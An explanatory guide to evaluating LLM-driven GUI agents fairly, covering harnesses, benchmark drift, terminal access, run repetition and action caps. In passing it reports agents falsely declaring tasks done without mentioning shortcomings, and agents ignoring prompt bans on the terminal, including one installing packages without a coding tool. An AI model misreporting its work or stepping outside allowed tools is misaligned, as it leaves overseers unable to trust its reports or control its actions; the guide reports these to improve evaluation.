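# How to evaluate LLM-driven GUI agents fairly: action budgets, repeated runs and manual verification of outcomes

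## What a GUI agent does and what its score measures

A GUI agent is a language model that operates software through its graphical user interface (GUI), which consists of the windows, menus, buttons and text fields that people use. Someone types a request in ordinary language, and the agent clicks, scrolls and types until it has finished the job or something stops it. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents*, describe how software testers and companies automating routine office work long relied on scripts, which followed fixed rules and needed rewriting whenever a layout changed. A model that can read a screenshot needs neither such a script nor an API (application programming interface), the channel through which one program normally sends commands to another. Many programs do not expose an API.

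Evaluators usually compare GUI agents by success rate, roughly the share of attempts that end with the task done. Published rates tend to be listed by model, but they also depend on how long the evaluators let the agent run, how many times they had it try each task, and who or what they chose to judge the result.

### From the first screenshot to the verdict

*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, reports on 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web. It includes the example of a very small office job. A spreadsheet of supplies has June figures of 130 for paper, 52 for ink and 18 for tape, and the agent is told to fill in the June total in the empty cell C5 and save.

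The harness, the program around the model, gives the model the instruction and a screenshot. In this test, the model doesn't get the document's text or an accessibility tree, the structured description of on-screen elements that screen readers use. The model adds up the column and sends a request to click at pixel position (210, 237), where C5 is. The harness performs the click in the browser, and a new screenshot shows C5 selected. The model then sends a request to type 200 and press Enter. The next screenshot shows 200 in the cell and the word "Saved" at the top of the window, because Excel for the web saves automatically. The model calls a tool named finish, which ends the run. After that, a checker, a script with no model in it, opens the saved file and confirms that C5 shows 200 and that the other cells have not changed.

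Each round of observing, deciding and acting is a step. A step can include several actions. For example, this harness has a batch tool that runs several browser actions in one call. A limit of 100 steps can therefore allow quite different amounts of work in different studies.

The harness can also stop a run. Most tasks in the office test allow 120 turns and two hours, with 50 more turns if the agent must deliver a second file. In many set-ups, a run that hits a limit can still pass if the work was already complete, because the checker inspects the final state regardless of how the run ended.

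An agent's call to finish is poor evidence of success, so someone or something else has to judge the outcome. Artificial Analysis counted 400 attempts that agents ended themselves and that lost points. In 349 of them, the agent reported the work as done and mentioned no shortcoming.

### Model, harness, environment and task

That run had four parts: the model, the harness, the environment and the task. The model is the language model with its settings, including reasoning effort, which controls how much the model writes out for itself before it acts. The harness supplies screenshots, carries out actions, keeps the memory of earlier steps and stops the run. The environment is the computer or website where the work happens, with its applications, accounts and files in their starting state. The task is the instruction and the rule for success. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026)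 uses much the same division (CUA stands for computer-use agent, another name for a GUI agent), and its experiments show how much one part can change a score.

The harness alone can change the score a lot. The team ran GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks described below. At low reasoning effort, the model scored 61.8% with a simple harness that called it directly. Inside Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, it scored 75.6% at the same effort but took about twice as long. The difference of nearly 14 points equals about seven tasks. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since another agent's score varied by only about two points over five runs, although an agent in the middle of the scale has more room to vary. At medium effort, however, the simple harness scored 8 points higher than Codex, and at high effort it scored 2 points higher.

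Reasoning effort affects the score by a similar amount. Raising it from low to medium increased the score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on those tasks from 33.6% to 57.6%, with the harness unchanged.

The environment gets less attention, but it can spoil a result without anyone noticing. Ordinary set-ups take two or three seconds to carry out an action and return a screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that takes less than three hundredths of a second. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra opened a Save As dialog in it, the screenshot it received was taken before the dialog appeared, and it had to request another. The team also wrote an application that records which clicks and keystrokes arrive, and used it to find several input errors in widely used tools. An agent whose keystrokes arrive wrong will fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

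*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tests a deliberately naive agent that only types a query into Google, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there. It solved 51 of 100 tasks from WebVoyager, a set of web tasks on which developers had reported success rates close to 90%. On 100 tasks from the paper's own, harder set, it solved 22. A good part of a high WebVoyager score therefore comes from tasks that hardly need an agent.

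Anyone quoting the 75.6% needs to state that it was measured with GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort in Codex, on that team's virtual machines and those 50 tasks.

### The test sets

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks in real applications on a Linux desktop, some spanning several programs. Each task has a configuration that sets up the starting state and a checker that returns pass or fail. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive and may not load properly, so the maintainers also accept results on the other 361.

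OSWorld-Verified is the July 2025 revision of OSWorld. The maintainers repaired tasks that users had reported as faulty and added support for Amazon's cloud, which allows a full evaluation to finish within an hour. They also run agents themselves under uniform settings for an official leaderboard. Scores from before and after the repairs are not directly comparable, and the maintainers ask researchers who use the revised version to compare their results with the new figures.

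*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes 108 workflows across desktop applications and 31 websites that the evaluator hosts. In one of them, the agent files an expense claim from noisy receipts, bank records and old reports, and a new email changes the facts halfway through. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. Scoring compares the final state with about 27 checkpoints per task. Checkers supply most of the score, and a judge, meaning a model that rules on success, supplies about 12%, for questions such as whether an email suits its context. The results include the share of tasks that the agent completed in full and a partial score.

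WebArena tests agents only in the browser. It has 812 tasks from 241 templates, so many are variants of one another. Its websites are simulations in a sandbox, and checkers apply rules written in advance. The sandbox lets agents explore freely, but as Xue and colleagues point out, full replicas of modern websites are hard to build, which limits the variety.

AndroidWorld covers phones. It has 116 tasks in 20 Android apps, and its checkers inspect the state of the device.

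Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that Xue and colleagues built, tests agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. Live pages change, so a fixed answer key would soon be wrong, and people judge the outcomes instead. At least two graders review each trajectory, the record of a run's actions and screenshots, and a third settles any disagreement. Grading by hand is slow, so Xue and colleagues also offer an automatic judge called WebJudge.

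### How the success rate comes about

Suppose a test has *N* tasks and the agent makes *n*ᵢ runs of task *i*, each from a clean starting state. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if run *j* of task *i* succeeded and 0 if it did not. Then

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} x_{ij}\right)$$

The inner sum gives each task its own rate, and the outer sum averages those rates over the tasks. The order makes a difference when some tasks have more runs than others. Say an easy task has ten runs, all successful, and a hard one has two, both failures. Pooling the runs gives 10 out of 12, or 83%. Averaging within each task first gives 50%, and the easy task no longer counts five times as much merely because someone ran it more often. (Where a test gives credit for half-finished work, fractions take the place of the ones and zeros, and the result is a mean score rather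 than a success rate.)

The problem is with the formula's inputs, not the formula itself, as this example with invented numbers shows. An agent runs each of four tasks three times, with a limit of 100 steps per run. Each cell gives the step at which the run ended and the state the agent left behind.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fill in a total and save | 8, correct | 9, correct | 8, correct |
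| Change a display setting | 22, correct | 61, correct | 25, wrong |
| Merge two documents | 48, correct, plus a stray edit | 70, correct | 90, correct, plus a stray edit |
| File an expense claim | 84, correct | 100, unfinished | 100, unfinished |

These twelve trajectories support all of the following success rates:

| Step limit | Runs counted | Rule for success | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
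| 100 | all three | the requested result is there | 75% |
| 50 | all three | the requested result is there | 42% |
| 100 | first only | the requested result is there | 100% |
| 100 | third only | the requested result is there | 50% |
| 100 | all three | the result is there and nothing else has changed | 58% |
| 50 | third only | either rule | 25% |

With a limit of 50, every run that needed longer counts as a failure. This assumes the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower limit, which is reasonable if it does not know the limit but doubtful if it does. The two rows that keep the limit of 100 and count a single run involve no trick, because an evaluator who could run each task only once would have got one of those results by chance and published it in good faith. Whether the stray edits matter depends on what the user would say about them, but a checker that looks only for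 the merged text will never detect them.

### Where scores stood in late 2026

When OSWorld came out in 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%. Yutori, an agent vendor, keeps a copy of the official results called the *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. In August 2026 it listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, from a single run with a limit of 100 steps, and the top system of any kind at 90.2%. Both scores are well above the human figure, but people were tested before the tasks were repaired and might also do better on the repaired ones. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash tied for the best score on the 50 OSWorld tasks that Aggarwal and colleagues used, at 91.6% with partial credit.

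OSWorld 2.0 leaves more room for improvement. In June 2026, the best configuration that XLANG Lab and collaborators tested used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with a limit of 500 steps. It fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The same model had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Partial scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 72.6% for that model on the subset of tasks that work without internet access, and Aggarwal and colleagues measured 76.9% for it on a subset of their own. The leaderboard at Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, from a run in which Anthropic had modified both the tasks and the grading. These figures do not form a ranking because no two of them come from the same tasks under the same rules.

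Full completion rates are much lower than partial scores. Claude Fable 5.1 has a partial score of 77.9% but completes 41.7% of tasks under the strict count. Sai, an agent from the company Simular, has a partial score of 73.0% on the same leaderboard and completes only 28.25%. The strict count is probably the relevant one for someone who wants an expense claim filed. By that count, all of these agents leave more than half of the long tasks unfinished.

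On short office work, by contrast, Artificial Analysis reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 98% on its 52 tasks, again with partial credit. The firm had tried to make the tasks harder but found no fair way to do so that would separate the leading models. Most of the points the leading models lost were on two tasks in which the agent has to follow a drawn line. The top four models all scored between 99.5% and 100% on the other 50, so their order in the table depends on those two tasks.

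## What to hold fixed before the first run

An evaluator first has to decide whether to compare models or finished products. To compare two models, the evaluator has to give both the same harness, tasks and machine. A comparison of finished products can leave each with its own harness, as long as the evaluator discloses this.

Even a shared harness can favour one model. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, using four agent programs, on 114 tasks that need both a graphical interface and a terminal, a text window for typing commands. The table gives results for three of the programs: the open-source OpenClaw, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

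| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Claude Code | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| Codex | 13.2% | 35.1% |

An evaluator who used only Claude Code would have found Claude 26 points ahead, and one who used only Codex would have found GPT-5.5 22 points ahead. The safest course is probably to run both models in an open-source harness and each in its maker's harness, then publish all four scores.

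### Settings to match or disclose

Two agents should have the same entries in this list, or the evaluator should publish the differences.

| Setting | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks | version of the task files, exact wording, any tasks left out |
| Starting state | disk snapshot, accounts, files, passwords the agent receives |
| Software | versions of the operating system, applications, browser and harness |
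| Screen | resolution, and any resizing before the model sees the image |
| Observations | screenshots only, or also an accessibility tree; how many earlier screenshots the model keeps |
| Tools | mouse and keyboard only, or also a terminal, code or open internet access |
| Model | exact version, reasoning effort, dates of the runs |

Small setup details can lower an agent's score. *OSWorld* asks people to state whether their results include the eight Google Drive tasks. If those tasks never load and the evaluator counts them as failures, an agent that would have scored 90% scores 88%. Some OSWorld tasks also need the administrator's password, and an agent can't complete them unless its harness provides it.

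Screen size matters because the model specifies clicks by pixel position. Aggarwal and colleagues use a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen. Some harnesses shrink the screenshot before passing it to the model. If the model receives a half-size image and outputs a click at (210, 237), the harness has to click at (420, 474).

Reasoning effort changes results on long tasks as well. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 5 fully completes 33.0% of the tasks at medium effort and 44.3% at maximum effort.

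A written list won't stop someone from changing a file by accident. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested agents on office records that change during a task. Before the first run, they computed hashes for 29 paths in their repository and for the container images, the packages from which their test applications run. A hash is a short code that changes whenever a file changes, and their program won't start a run if any hash no longer matches. A provider can still alter a hosted model without changing its name, so the table includes the run dates.

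### Environment drift

Environment drift is a change in the software or websites between one run of a task and the next. The best account of it is *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) by XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld. The group spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before releasing them in April 2024. Over the next fifteen months it collected about 300 reports of problems, and some ten people spent about two months on repairs.

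Many of the problems came from the websites themselves. Google and several shopping sites detected that the agents were automated and blocked them or showed them CAPTCHAs. NBA.com refused connections from some regions. Car rental sites changed how their pages load. One task required a file exported from speedtest.net, but the site had removed the export button. An agent run on these sites in 2025 therefore faced a different test from one run in 2024, even though the task had the same name and number.

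Drift can also start on the evaluator's own machines. In one task, the agent has to paste a picture where the cursor is, and a set-up script puts the cursor on the ninth line by pressing the down arrow eight times. If the word processor is still loading, the keystrokes are lost and the agent starts from the wrong state. On some cloud machines, LibreOffice took a minute to open for the first time. XLANG Lab reports that scores rose and fell with the speed of the computer, a result it describes as close to absurd.

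The group made the set-up scripts wait for each application to open, routed some tasks through proxies, gave others a fixed internet address, and replaced a few heavily protected sites with similar ones. It marked the tasks most likely to change again. It also corrected faulty checkers and ambiguous instructions, which can also make identical runs differ.

Repairing a benchmark also changes it. XLANG Lab writes that it mostly changed the checkers and reworded tasks only when it had to. But Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the benchmark and found that the July 2025 update changed most of the instructions, and that the maintainers have changed about another 10% since then. Either way, the name "OSWorld-Verified" doesn't identify one fixed set of tasks, so a report should give the exact version of the files. XLANG Lab also complains that some groups edited tasks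 privately and got higher scores that couldn't be compared with other results.

If a tenth of the test has changed since last year, a score published then is a poor baseline. The practical solution is to rerun the older agent alongside the new one, on the same machines in the same week.

### Live websites or hosted copies

Evaluators can avoid most web drift by hosting copies of the sites. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) provides replicas of 11 well-known sites, including Airbnb, Amazon and Gmail, with 112 tasks. Prices, messages, dates and time zones stay fixed. The agent starts logged in, there are no CAPTCHAs, and anyone can recreate the same conditions later. Evaluators can also switch on slow connections or error messages, and the agent can complete a purchase without spending money.

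The objection to testing agents on copies of websites is that the copies are simpler than the originals. Garg and colleagues say that earlier simulated sites can lead to agents that do well on the copies but generalise poorly. Their own replicas are more detailed but still leave out logins and CAPTCHAs, which are part of booking a flight through an agent. A score on copies is therefore stronger evidence of how two agents compare than of how often either would succeed on the real web.

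The share of a benchmark that depends on live sites varies partly with the definition used. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks rely on live data. Aggarwal and colleagues asked whether a task requires the agent to use any live public service. Three people judged each of the 369 tasks, and the team kept only the 295 that all three accepted, dropping 74 (20%).

Hosted copies of websites are the better choice for most comparisons, but evaluators should also run a small set of tasks on live sites and report those results separately. On the live tasks, they should alternate between the agents and run both from the same network location, so that a redesign or a block affects both.

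### May the agent use a terminal?

In one OSWorld task, the agent must fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would click and drag, but an agent with a terminal can pass by editing the file with a few lines of Python, without using the spreadsheet program, because the checker inspects only the final state.

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld's 361 tasks and estimated that about 15% need only a terminal. One such task is to close a frozen word processor from the command line. In a further 30%, a terminal and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking. Together, the two groups make up about 160 tasks. One reviewer sorted every task by hand, and a second checked a random sample.

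A later experiment suggests that the share is much higher for current models. Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on OSWorld without showing it the screen at all. It could use only commands and code, including code that controls the browser. It completed 79.1% of the tasks, and the same model working only with screenshots, mouse and keyboard completed 77.3%. The blind agent also took half as many steps, 14.3 per task compared with 29.0. The averages hide some variety: in the image editor GIMP the blind agent was 15 points ahead, and in the word processor it was 9 points behind. (A judge model, whose verdicts people audited, scored both agents on whether they had done what the user wanted. The official checkers sometimes insist on a particular state of the interface, so these figures don't belong next to leaderboard scores.)

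One view is that any route to the goal should count, because a user who wants an expense claim filed doesn't care whether the agent did it by clicking. *CUAWright* (2026) takes this furthest, with a harness that gives the model only a terminal. On six benchmarks covering web, desktop and design software, this harness did better and cost less than those that used only the interface or combined it with a terminal.

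The other view is that a GUI benchmark is meant to measure interface use, and an agent that edits the file directly avoids what is being tested. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) follows this view and bars its screen agents from running code or shell commands or editing files directly. They must make every change through visible operations on the screen.

Interface skill matters for some work. When Li and colleagues limited agents to a terminal on 114 tasks they had designed to need both the terminal and the graphical interface, no model passed more than 3.5%. In *OpenComputer* (2026), screen agents passed more tasks than a terminal agent even after the evaluators had removed the applications that don't suit a terminal. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 75.2% and 73.0% through the interface, but took 288 and 622 seconds per task, compared with 141 for the terminal agent. When both channels offer exactly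 the same operations, the choice may hardly affect the score. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026), the same model's scores through the two channels were within four points of each other on each of four competitions.

Both views are reasonable, and the choice should depend on the evaluator's purpose. A company buying an agent should allow whatever tools the agent will have at work, while a researcher studying how models read screens should forbid the terminal. Ranking the two kinds of agent in one list without saying so is unfair. Yutori's copy of the official OSWorld-Verified results has a workable format. Its columns show whether each agent had an accessibility tree, coding actions or several attempts, and models with neither an accessibility tree nor coding actions have a separate list. The 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 comes from that list, and the 90.2% from the full board.

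A ban on command-line use also needs enforcement. *GUI vs. CLI* relies on the prompt, which agents don't always follow. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for spreadsheets in a harness that had given it no coding tool, presumably through a terminal window on the desktop. Aggarwal and colleagues put the agent program's own shell on a separate machine, where it can't reach the task's files, but the agent can still use a terminal application if the desktop has one. Removing that application makes some OSWorld tasks impossible, so the evaluator has to either remove it and drop those tasks, or keep it and search the trajectories for terminal use.

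### Which runs to repeat

Some runs fail before the agent has had a fair chance, for example because the virtual machine doesn't start or the model's provider has an outage. The evaluator voids these runs and repeats them. A run counts as a failure if the agent clicks the wrong button, gives up or uses up its steps. Aggarwal and colleagues apply this rule.

The trouble starts when someone looks for infrastructure failures only among the bad results. Suppose an agent has an even chance on each of 20 tasks and succeeds on 10. A page loaded slowly in eight of the runs, four successes and four failures, and the delay made no difference to the outcome. The expected score depends on which runs the evaluator repeats:

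| Runs repeated | Number | Expected successes | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| slow runs that failed | 4 | 12 | 60% |
| all slow runs | 8 | 10 | 50% |
| every failure, once | 10 | 15 | 75% |

The score in the second row is ten points higher, although nobody invented a result. There was a valid reason to repeat each of the four failures, but the four successes that could have been repeated for the same reason stayed in the count. In general, if an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p* and the evaluator repeats a fraction *f* of its failures, the expected score rises from *p* to *p* + *f p*(1 − *p*). The gain is largest for tasks the agent completes about half the time. It is also likely to go to the evaluator's own agent, since people look hardest for reasons to repeat a failure when they want the agent to succeed.

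Before the first run, Kadu and colleagues wrote down what would make a run invalid. They then decided whether each run was valid before considering whether it had succeeded. They limited replacements for invalid runs to a fixed reserve of two per cell of the design and six per block of the study. A valid run that used up its actions counted as a failure. They report using no replacements in the insurance-claim part of the study.

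Some runs are hard to classify, so the rules for counting them should be set early. In the same study, a record was supposed to change after the agent had seen it, but in some runs the change might never happen. The rules for the insurance tasks counted such a run as a failure, while the rules for the clinic-booking tasks called for replacing it because the intended test had not taken place. Either rule is defensible if it is chosen before anyone sees the results. Runs that encounter CAPTCHAs on live sites also need a rule set in advance.

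The evaluator should publish the number of void runs for each agent, with the reasons. A slow agent may have more void runs because it is exposed to outages for longer. A large gap between agents without such an explanation suggests that the rule for voiding runs was looser for one of them, or that one harness is faulty.

### Checking the mouse and keyboard

A faulty harness can also spoil runs that look valid, because its errors look like the agent's mistakes in the trajectory. CUA-AutoDebug, the test application that Aggarwal and colleagues built, finds these faults in two stages. In the first, which uses no model, a script sends a known list of clicks, drags, scrolls and keystrokes to the virtual machine, and the application records what arrives. The second gives a model a trivial instruction, such as clicking a coloured square, and compares the action the model output, the action the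 harness performed and the input the application received. This shows whether the model chose the wrong action or the harness carried out the right one incorrectly.

The interface supported 94 of the 100 cases on the list. The team ran each of these five times through a common set-up based on PyAutoGUI, a Python library for controlling the mouse and keyboard, and eleven cases failed. Typing "<" produced ">", so an agent that correctly wrote a spreadsheet formula with "<" would have entered one with ">". Accented letters disappeared. After repairs, all 94 cases passed every time.

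The harnesses also had bugs. One for Gemini turned a request to scroll down five clicks into a scroll up of 600, and typed the name of the F5 key instead of pressing it. One for Qwen3.5 released the Ctrl key before clicking and ignored every tool call after the first. If the harnesses had not been checked, these bugs would have affected any comparison of the two models.

The rule on terminals also affects whether an agent can recover from input faults. In one task that Li and colleagues describe, the typing tool couldn't enter Chinese characters in an insurance form. The agent tried twice, then used the terminal to send the keystrokes another way and finished the task. An agent limited to the screen couldn't have used this workaround.

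### A separate development set

Debugging the harness, rewording the prompt and choosing a reasoning effort all take trial runs. Those runs should use a separate set of tasks, called the development set, and the evaluator shouldn't use the test set until the choices are final. Otherwise the agent's builders keep changes that happen to suit the test tasks, and the score rises without the agent improving on other tasks.

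Aggarwal and colleagues measured this effect in a related problem. They asked a coding agent to find a method for predicting a model's score on 107 OSWorld 2.0 tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had results from six models and could see its prediction error on those six after each attempt. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model, whose results the team had withheld, rose from 3.90 points to 4.00.

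The development and test sets should also be split by template. Many WebArena tasks share a template, so a random split would put near-copies of the same task in both sets. If someone changes the prompt based on a failed test run, that task and all others from its template now belong to the development set.

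## Limiting the number of actions

Some runs would never end without a limit on the number of actions. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao et al., 2026) describes a small model that had to create a Reddit post on a real phone. The community required a flair, a topic label, before the Post button would work. The model kept pressing the disabled button until it ran out of steps. After further training, it found the missing flair and finished in 22 steps.

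A cap on actions stops agents that are stuck in loops, keeps the cost of an evaluation predictable and gives every agent the same limit. It also affects the score, because a run that reaches the cap before the task is done counts as a failure, even if the agent needed only one more click. A success rate with a cap of 50 is therefore the share of runs in which the agent succeeded within 50 actions, and it doesn't show how many of the other runs would have succeeded with more.

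### What counts as one action

The length of an agent's run depends on the unit used to count it, for example replies or actions. Suppose an agent has to enter a figure in a spreadsheet. In its first reply it zooms in on the screenshot to read a label, and in its second it runs a shell command to find the figure in a file. Its third reply contains three actions: click the cell, type the figure and press Enter. It presses Ctrl+S in its fourth reply and calls finish in its fifth.

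| Unit | What the evaluator counts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model turn | every reply from the model | 5 |
| Single action | the zoom, the shell command, the click, the typing and two key presses | 6 |
| Interface action | the click, the typing and two key presses | 4 |
| Batch | each group of interface actions sent together | 2 |

The agent enters the figure and saves the file within a cap of four interface actions, but a cap of four single actions ends the run before the agent presses Enter.

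Model turns are the easiest unit to count, but they favour agents that send many actions at once. In *OSWorld 2.0*, a step is one turn. With batching switched on, Claude Opus 4.8 made an average of 482 tool calls per task in only 103 steps. With one call per step, it averaged 190 of each. The cap was 500 steps in both cases. If it had been 500 tool calls, the average batched run would have come close to the limit, and a good many runs would probably have hit it. (Batching also saves time, which is a separate matter.)

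Counting single actions removes that advantage, but the evaluator still has to decide what counts as one action. Most tools let an agent type a whole sentence in one action, but some agents press the keys one at a time. The evaluator also has to decide whether to count waits, which made up 14% of all actions in the trajectories that *OSWorld 2.0* analysed. If waits count, a slow computer leaves the agent fewer actions for the task.

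*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (openJiuwen Team, Huawei, 2026) counts only interface actions and allows 100 per task. These actions are clicking, typing, pressing keys, scrolling, dragging, moving the cursor, and opening, raising or closing a window. Looking at the screen, reading files and running shell commands do not count. According to the team, agent frameworks on the OSWorld leaderboard count actions in the same way.

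It makes sense not to count looking at the screen toward the action limit, because counting it gives the agent an incentive to act without looking. But the count can then miss most of the work. The team ran its agent on 26 tasks in the image editor GIMP, with and without a feature that returns a new picture of the window after each action. Without the feature, the agent had to request those pictures, and interface actions rose by 12%, from 201 to 226, while model calls rose by 55%, from 331 to 513. Under a cap on interface actions, the two versions would have looked nearly equal.

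Leaving shell commands out of the action count is harder to defend. Epoch AI's review of OSWorld suggests that roughly 45% of the tasks can be done entirely or largely from a terminal. On those tasks, an agent whose shell commands aren't counted has almost no limit on its actions.

This affects how to read the team's main result. Its agent scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified with Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic's agent scored 83.4% with the same model. The team says both had a 100-step budget, but the leaderboard lists Anthropic's entry as a general model rather than an agent framework, so a step may not mean the same thing for both. Some of the ten-point gap could come from that difference.

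For most comparisons, it is probably safest to cap the number of individual actions of every kind, including shell commands, and to report the number of model turns as well. The evaluator should also state whether waits, screenshot requests, failed actions and the call to finish count toward the cap.

### Sub-agents and parallel workers

Many harnesses divide the work among several models, and a cap often applies to only one of them. *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents VLAA-GUI, a harness in which a manager model operates the screen. The manager can call other models to write code, search the web or locate something on the screen. Each call counts as one of the manager's actions, however much work the other model does.

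The team also added parts of VLAA-GUI to another agent, CoAct-1, and tested it with a cap of 100 manager steps. The manager used Gemini 3 Flash, while the coding and search agents used the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comparisons between versions of CoAct-1 are fair because the coding and search agents kept the same models throughout, but it would be misleading to compare the result with that of a Gemini 3 Flash agent that does everything itself in 100 steps.

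Agents can also do work that the limit doesn't count, either before the count begins or alongside it. The openJiuwen agent starts with a read-only inspection of the computer that may take 20 model calls, none of which count towards its 100 actions. In *From Interaction to Capability*, Chen, Li and Qin (2026) cap the number of "controller rounds", each of which is one decision about the next action. Their agent also uses a model to list the task's requirements and to judge from the screen which of them it has met, but those calls don't count as rounds.

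Parallel workers also complicate a cap on actions. Suppose an agent has to compare prices on four websites and assigns each site to a separate worker. If each worker takes 25 actions, the agent has used 100 in total. If the evaluator caps each worker at 100 actions, this agent can take 400, while a single-worker agent can take only 100.

Actions also add up when an agent attempts a task several times and submits the best attempt. Agent S3, a harness that several other teams build on, can do this. With ten attempts of up to 100 steps each, its real limit is 1,000 steps. The evaluator should cap the total number of actions across all workers and attempts.

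### Ways to set the cap

The simplest method is to set the same step limit for every task. OSWorld results usually use a limit of 15, 50 or 100 steps. This works well when all the tasks in a test set are about the same length, but otherwise it gives short tasks far more spare steps than long ones.

A cap can instead depend on the number of steps a person takes. *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese phone apps and allows three times as many steps as a recorded human solution. On SPA-Bench, another set of phone tasks, Chen and colleagues use a tighter cap of twice the human number plus one. The table applies both rules, and a flat cap of 50, to three tasks from *MobileBench-OL*.

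| Task | Human steps | Three times | Twice plus one | Flat cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search for Pokémon in a video app | 4 | 12 | 9 | 50 |
| Contact the video app's customer service | 4 | 12 | 9 | 50 |
| Find four books and follow their authors | 31 | 93 | 63 | 50 |

The flat cap leaves only 19 spare steps for the books but 46 for the Pokémon search. The human-based rules correct this, but they give the two four-step tasks the same allowance, which is hard to justify. The customer service page is hidden deep in the app, and Wu, Yang and colleagues rate that task as hard because the agent has to explore. The recorded path is only four steps long because it leaves out this exploration. An agent that tries two wrong menus and finds its way back could easily run out of steps.

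AndroidWorld's software caps each task at ten steps per point of the complexity score that the benchmark's creators gave it. The score can reflect difficulties that a short path doesn't show, but a poorly chosen score makes the cap too high or too low.

Wu, Hao and colleagues set the step limit for each *MobileGym* task by hand, at 15, 30, 45 or 60, and checked that it comfortably exceeds the length of the shortest solution. Tasks that require the agent to answer a question get 15 more steps, because the agent has to enter its answer in an on-screen form. Setting limits by hand takes more work than using a formula, and the limits may leave less room in a different environment. The successful runs the team compared took about 20% more steps on a real phone than on the simulated one.

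Any of these methods can work if few runs reach the cap. To choose the cap, the evaluator can run the strongest available agents on the development set with a very generous limit, then set the cap well above the point where extra actions add few successes. Every agent gets the same cap, and the evaluator publishes how many of each agent's runs reached it.

### When the cap changes the ranking

Han and colleagues ran several models in VLAA-GUI on 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks and published scores at three caps.

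| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.1% | 71.1% | 71.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.6% | 71.0% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 66.8% | 72.5% |

Sonnet leads Gemini by more than 12 points at 15 steps but trails it by 0.8 points at 100. Between 50 and 100 steps, Gemini gains nearly six points and Sonnet almost none. Sonnet also leads Opus 4.5 by 5.5 points at 15 steps but trails it by 3.2 at 100.

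Gemini's 0.8-point lead over Sonnet at 100 steps is weak evidence that Gemini is better at that limit, because the gap is about three tasks and each score comes from a single pass through the test set. The table does support the conclusion that Sonnet's large lead at 15 steps had disappeared by 100. The change between Sonnet and Opus is somewhat more reliable, at about 12 tasks, but it also needs repeated runs.

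The curve depends on the harness as well as the model. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-HARVEST*, used a model to rewrite harnesses automatically, then froze them and tested them at the same three caps. With their harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.4% at 15 steps and 79.1% at 100, a gain of under six points. In VLAA-GUI the same model gained almost 21 points. The gap between the two harnesses was therefore 22 points at 15 steps and 7 at 100. Yang and colleagues had tuned their harnesses with a 15-step cap, which probably favoured changes that help an agent finish quickly.

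Their results also show that some models gain little from extra actions. Raising the cap from 15 to 100 actions added 6.0 points for GPT-5 but only 0.85 for Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model.

Whether a feature helps can depend on the cap. VLAA-GUI includes a planner that makes the agent check its work before it may finish. With Gemini 3 Flash and a cap of 50, the agent scored 63.1% with the planner and 66.0% without it. With a cap of 100, it scored 68.8% with the planner and 67.3% without. This is plausibly because checking takes steps, which the agent can spare only under the higher cap. The differences are small enough that luck may have contributed.

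On longer tasks, the same effects appear at higher caps. *OSWorld 2.0* compares caps of 150, 300 and 500 steps, and GPT-5.5 fully completed about 14% of the tasks at each one. (The main results table gives 13.0% at 500.) The model averaged 95 steps per task, so most of its runs probably ended before reaching the lowest cap.

Claude Opus 4.7, sending one call per step, averaged 318 steps under the 500-step cap and completed 13.9% of the tasks. At least 48% of its runs must have gone past 150 steps, because with a smaller share the average would be below 318 even if all of those runs had lasted the full 500. A cap of 150 would have cut those runs off. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are almost level at 500 steps, but GPT-5.5 would very likely have come out ahead at 150.

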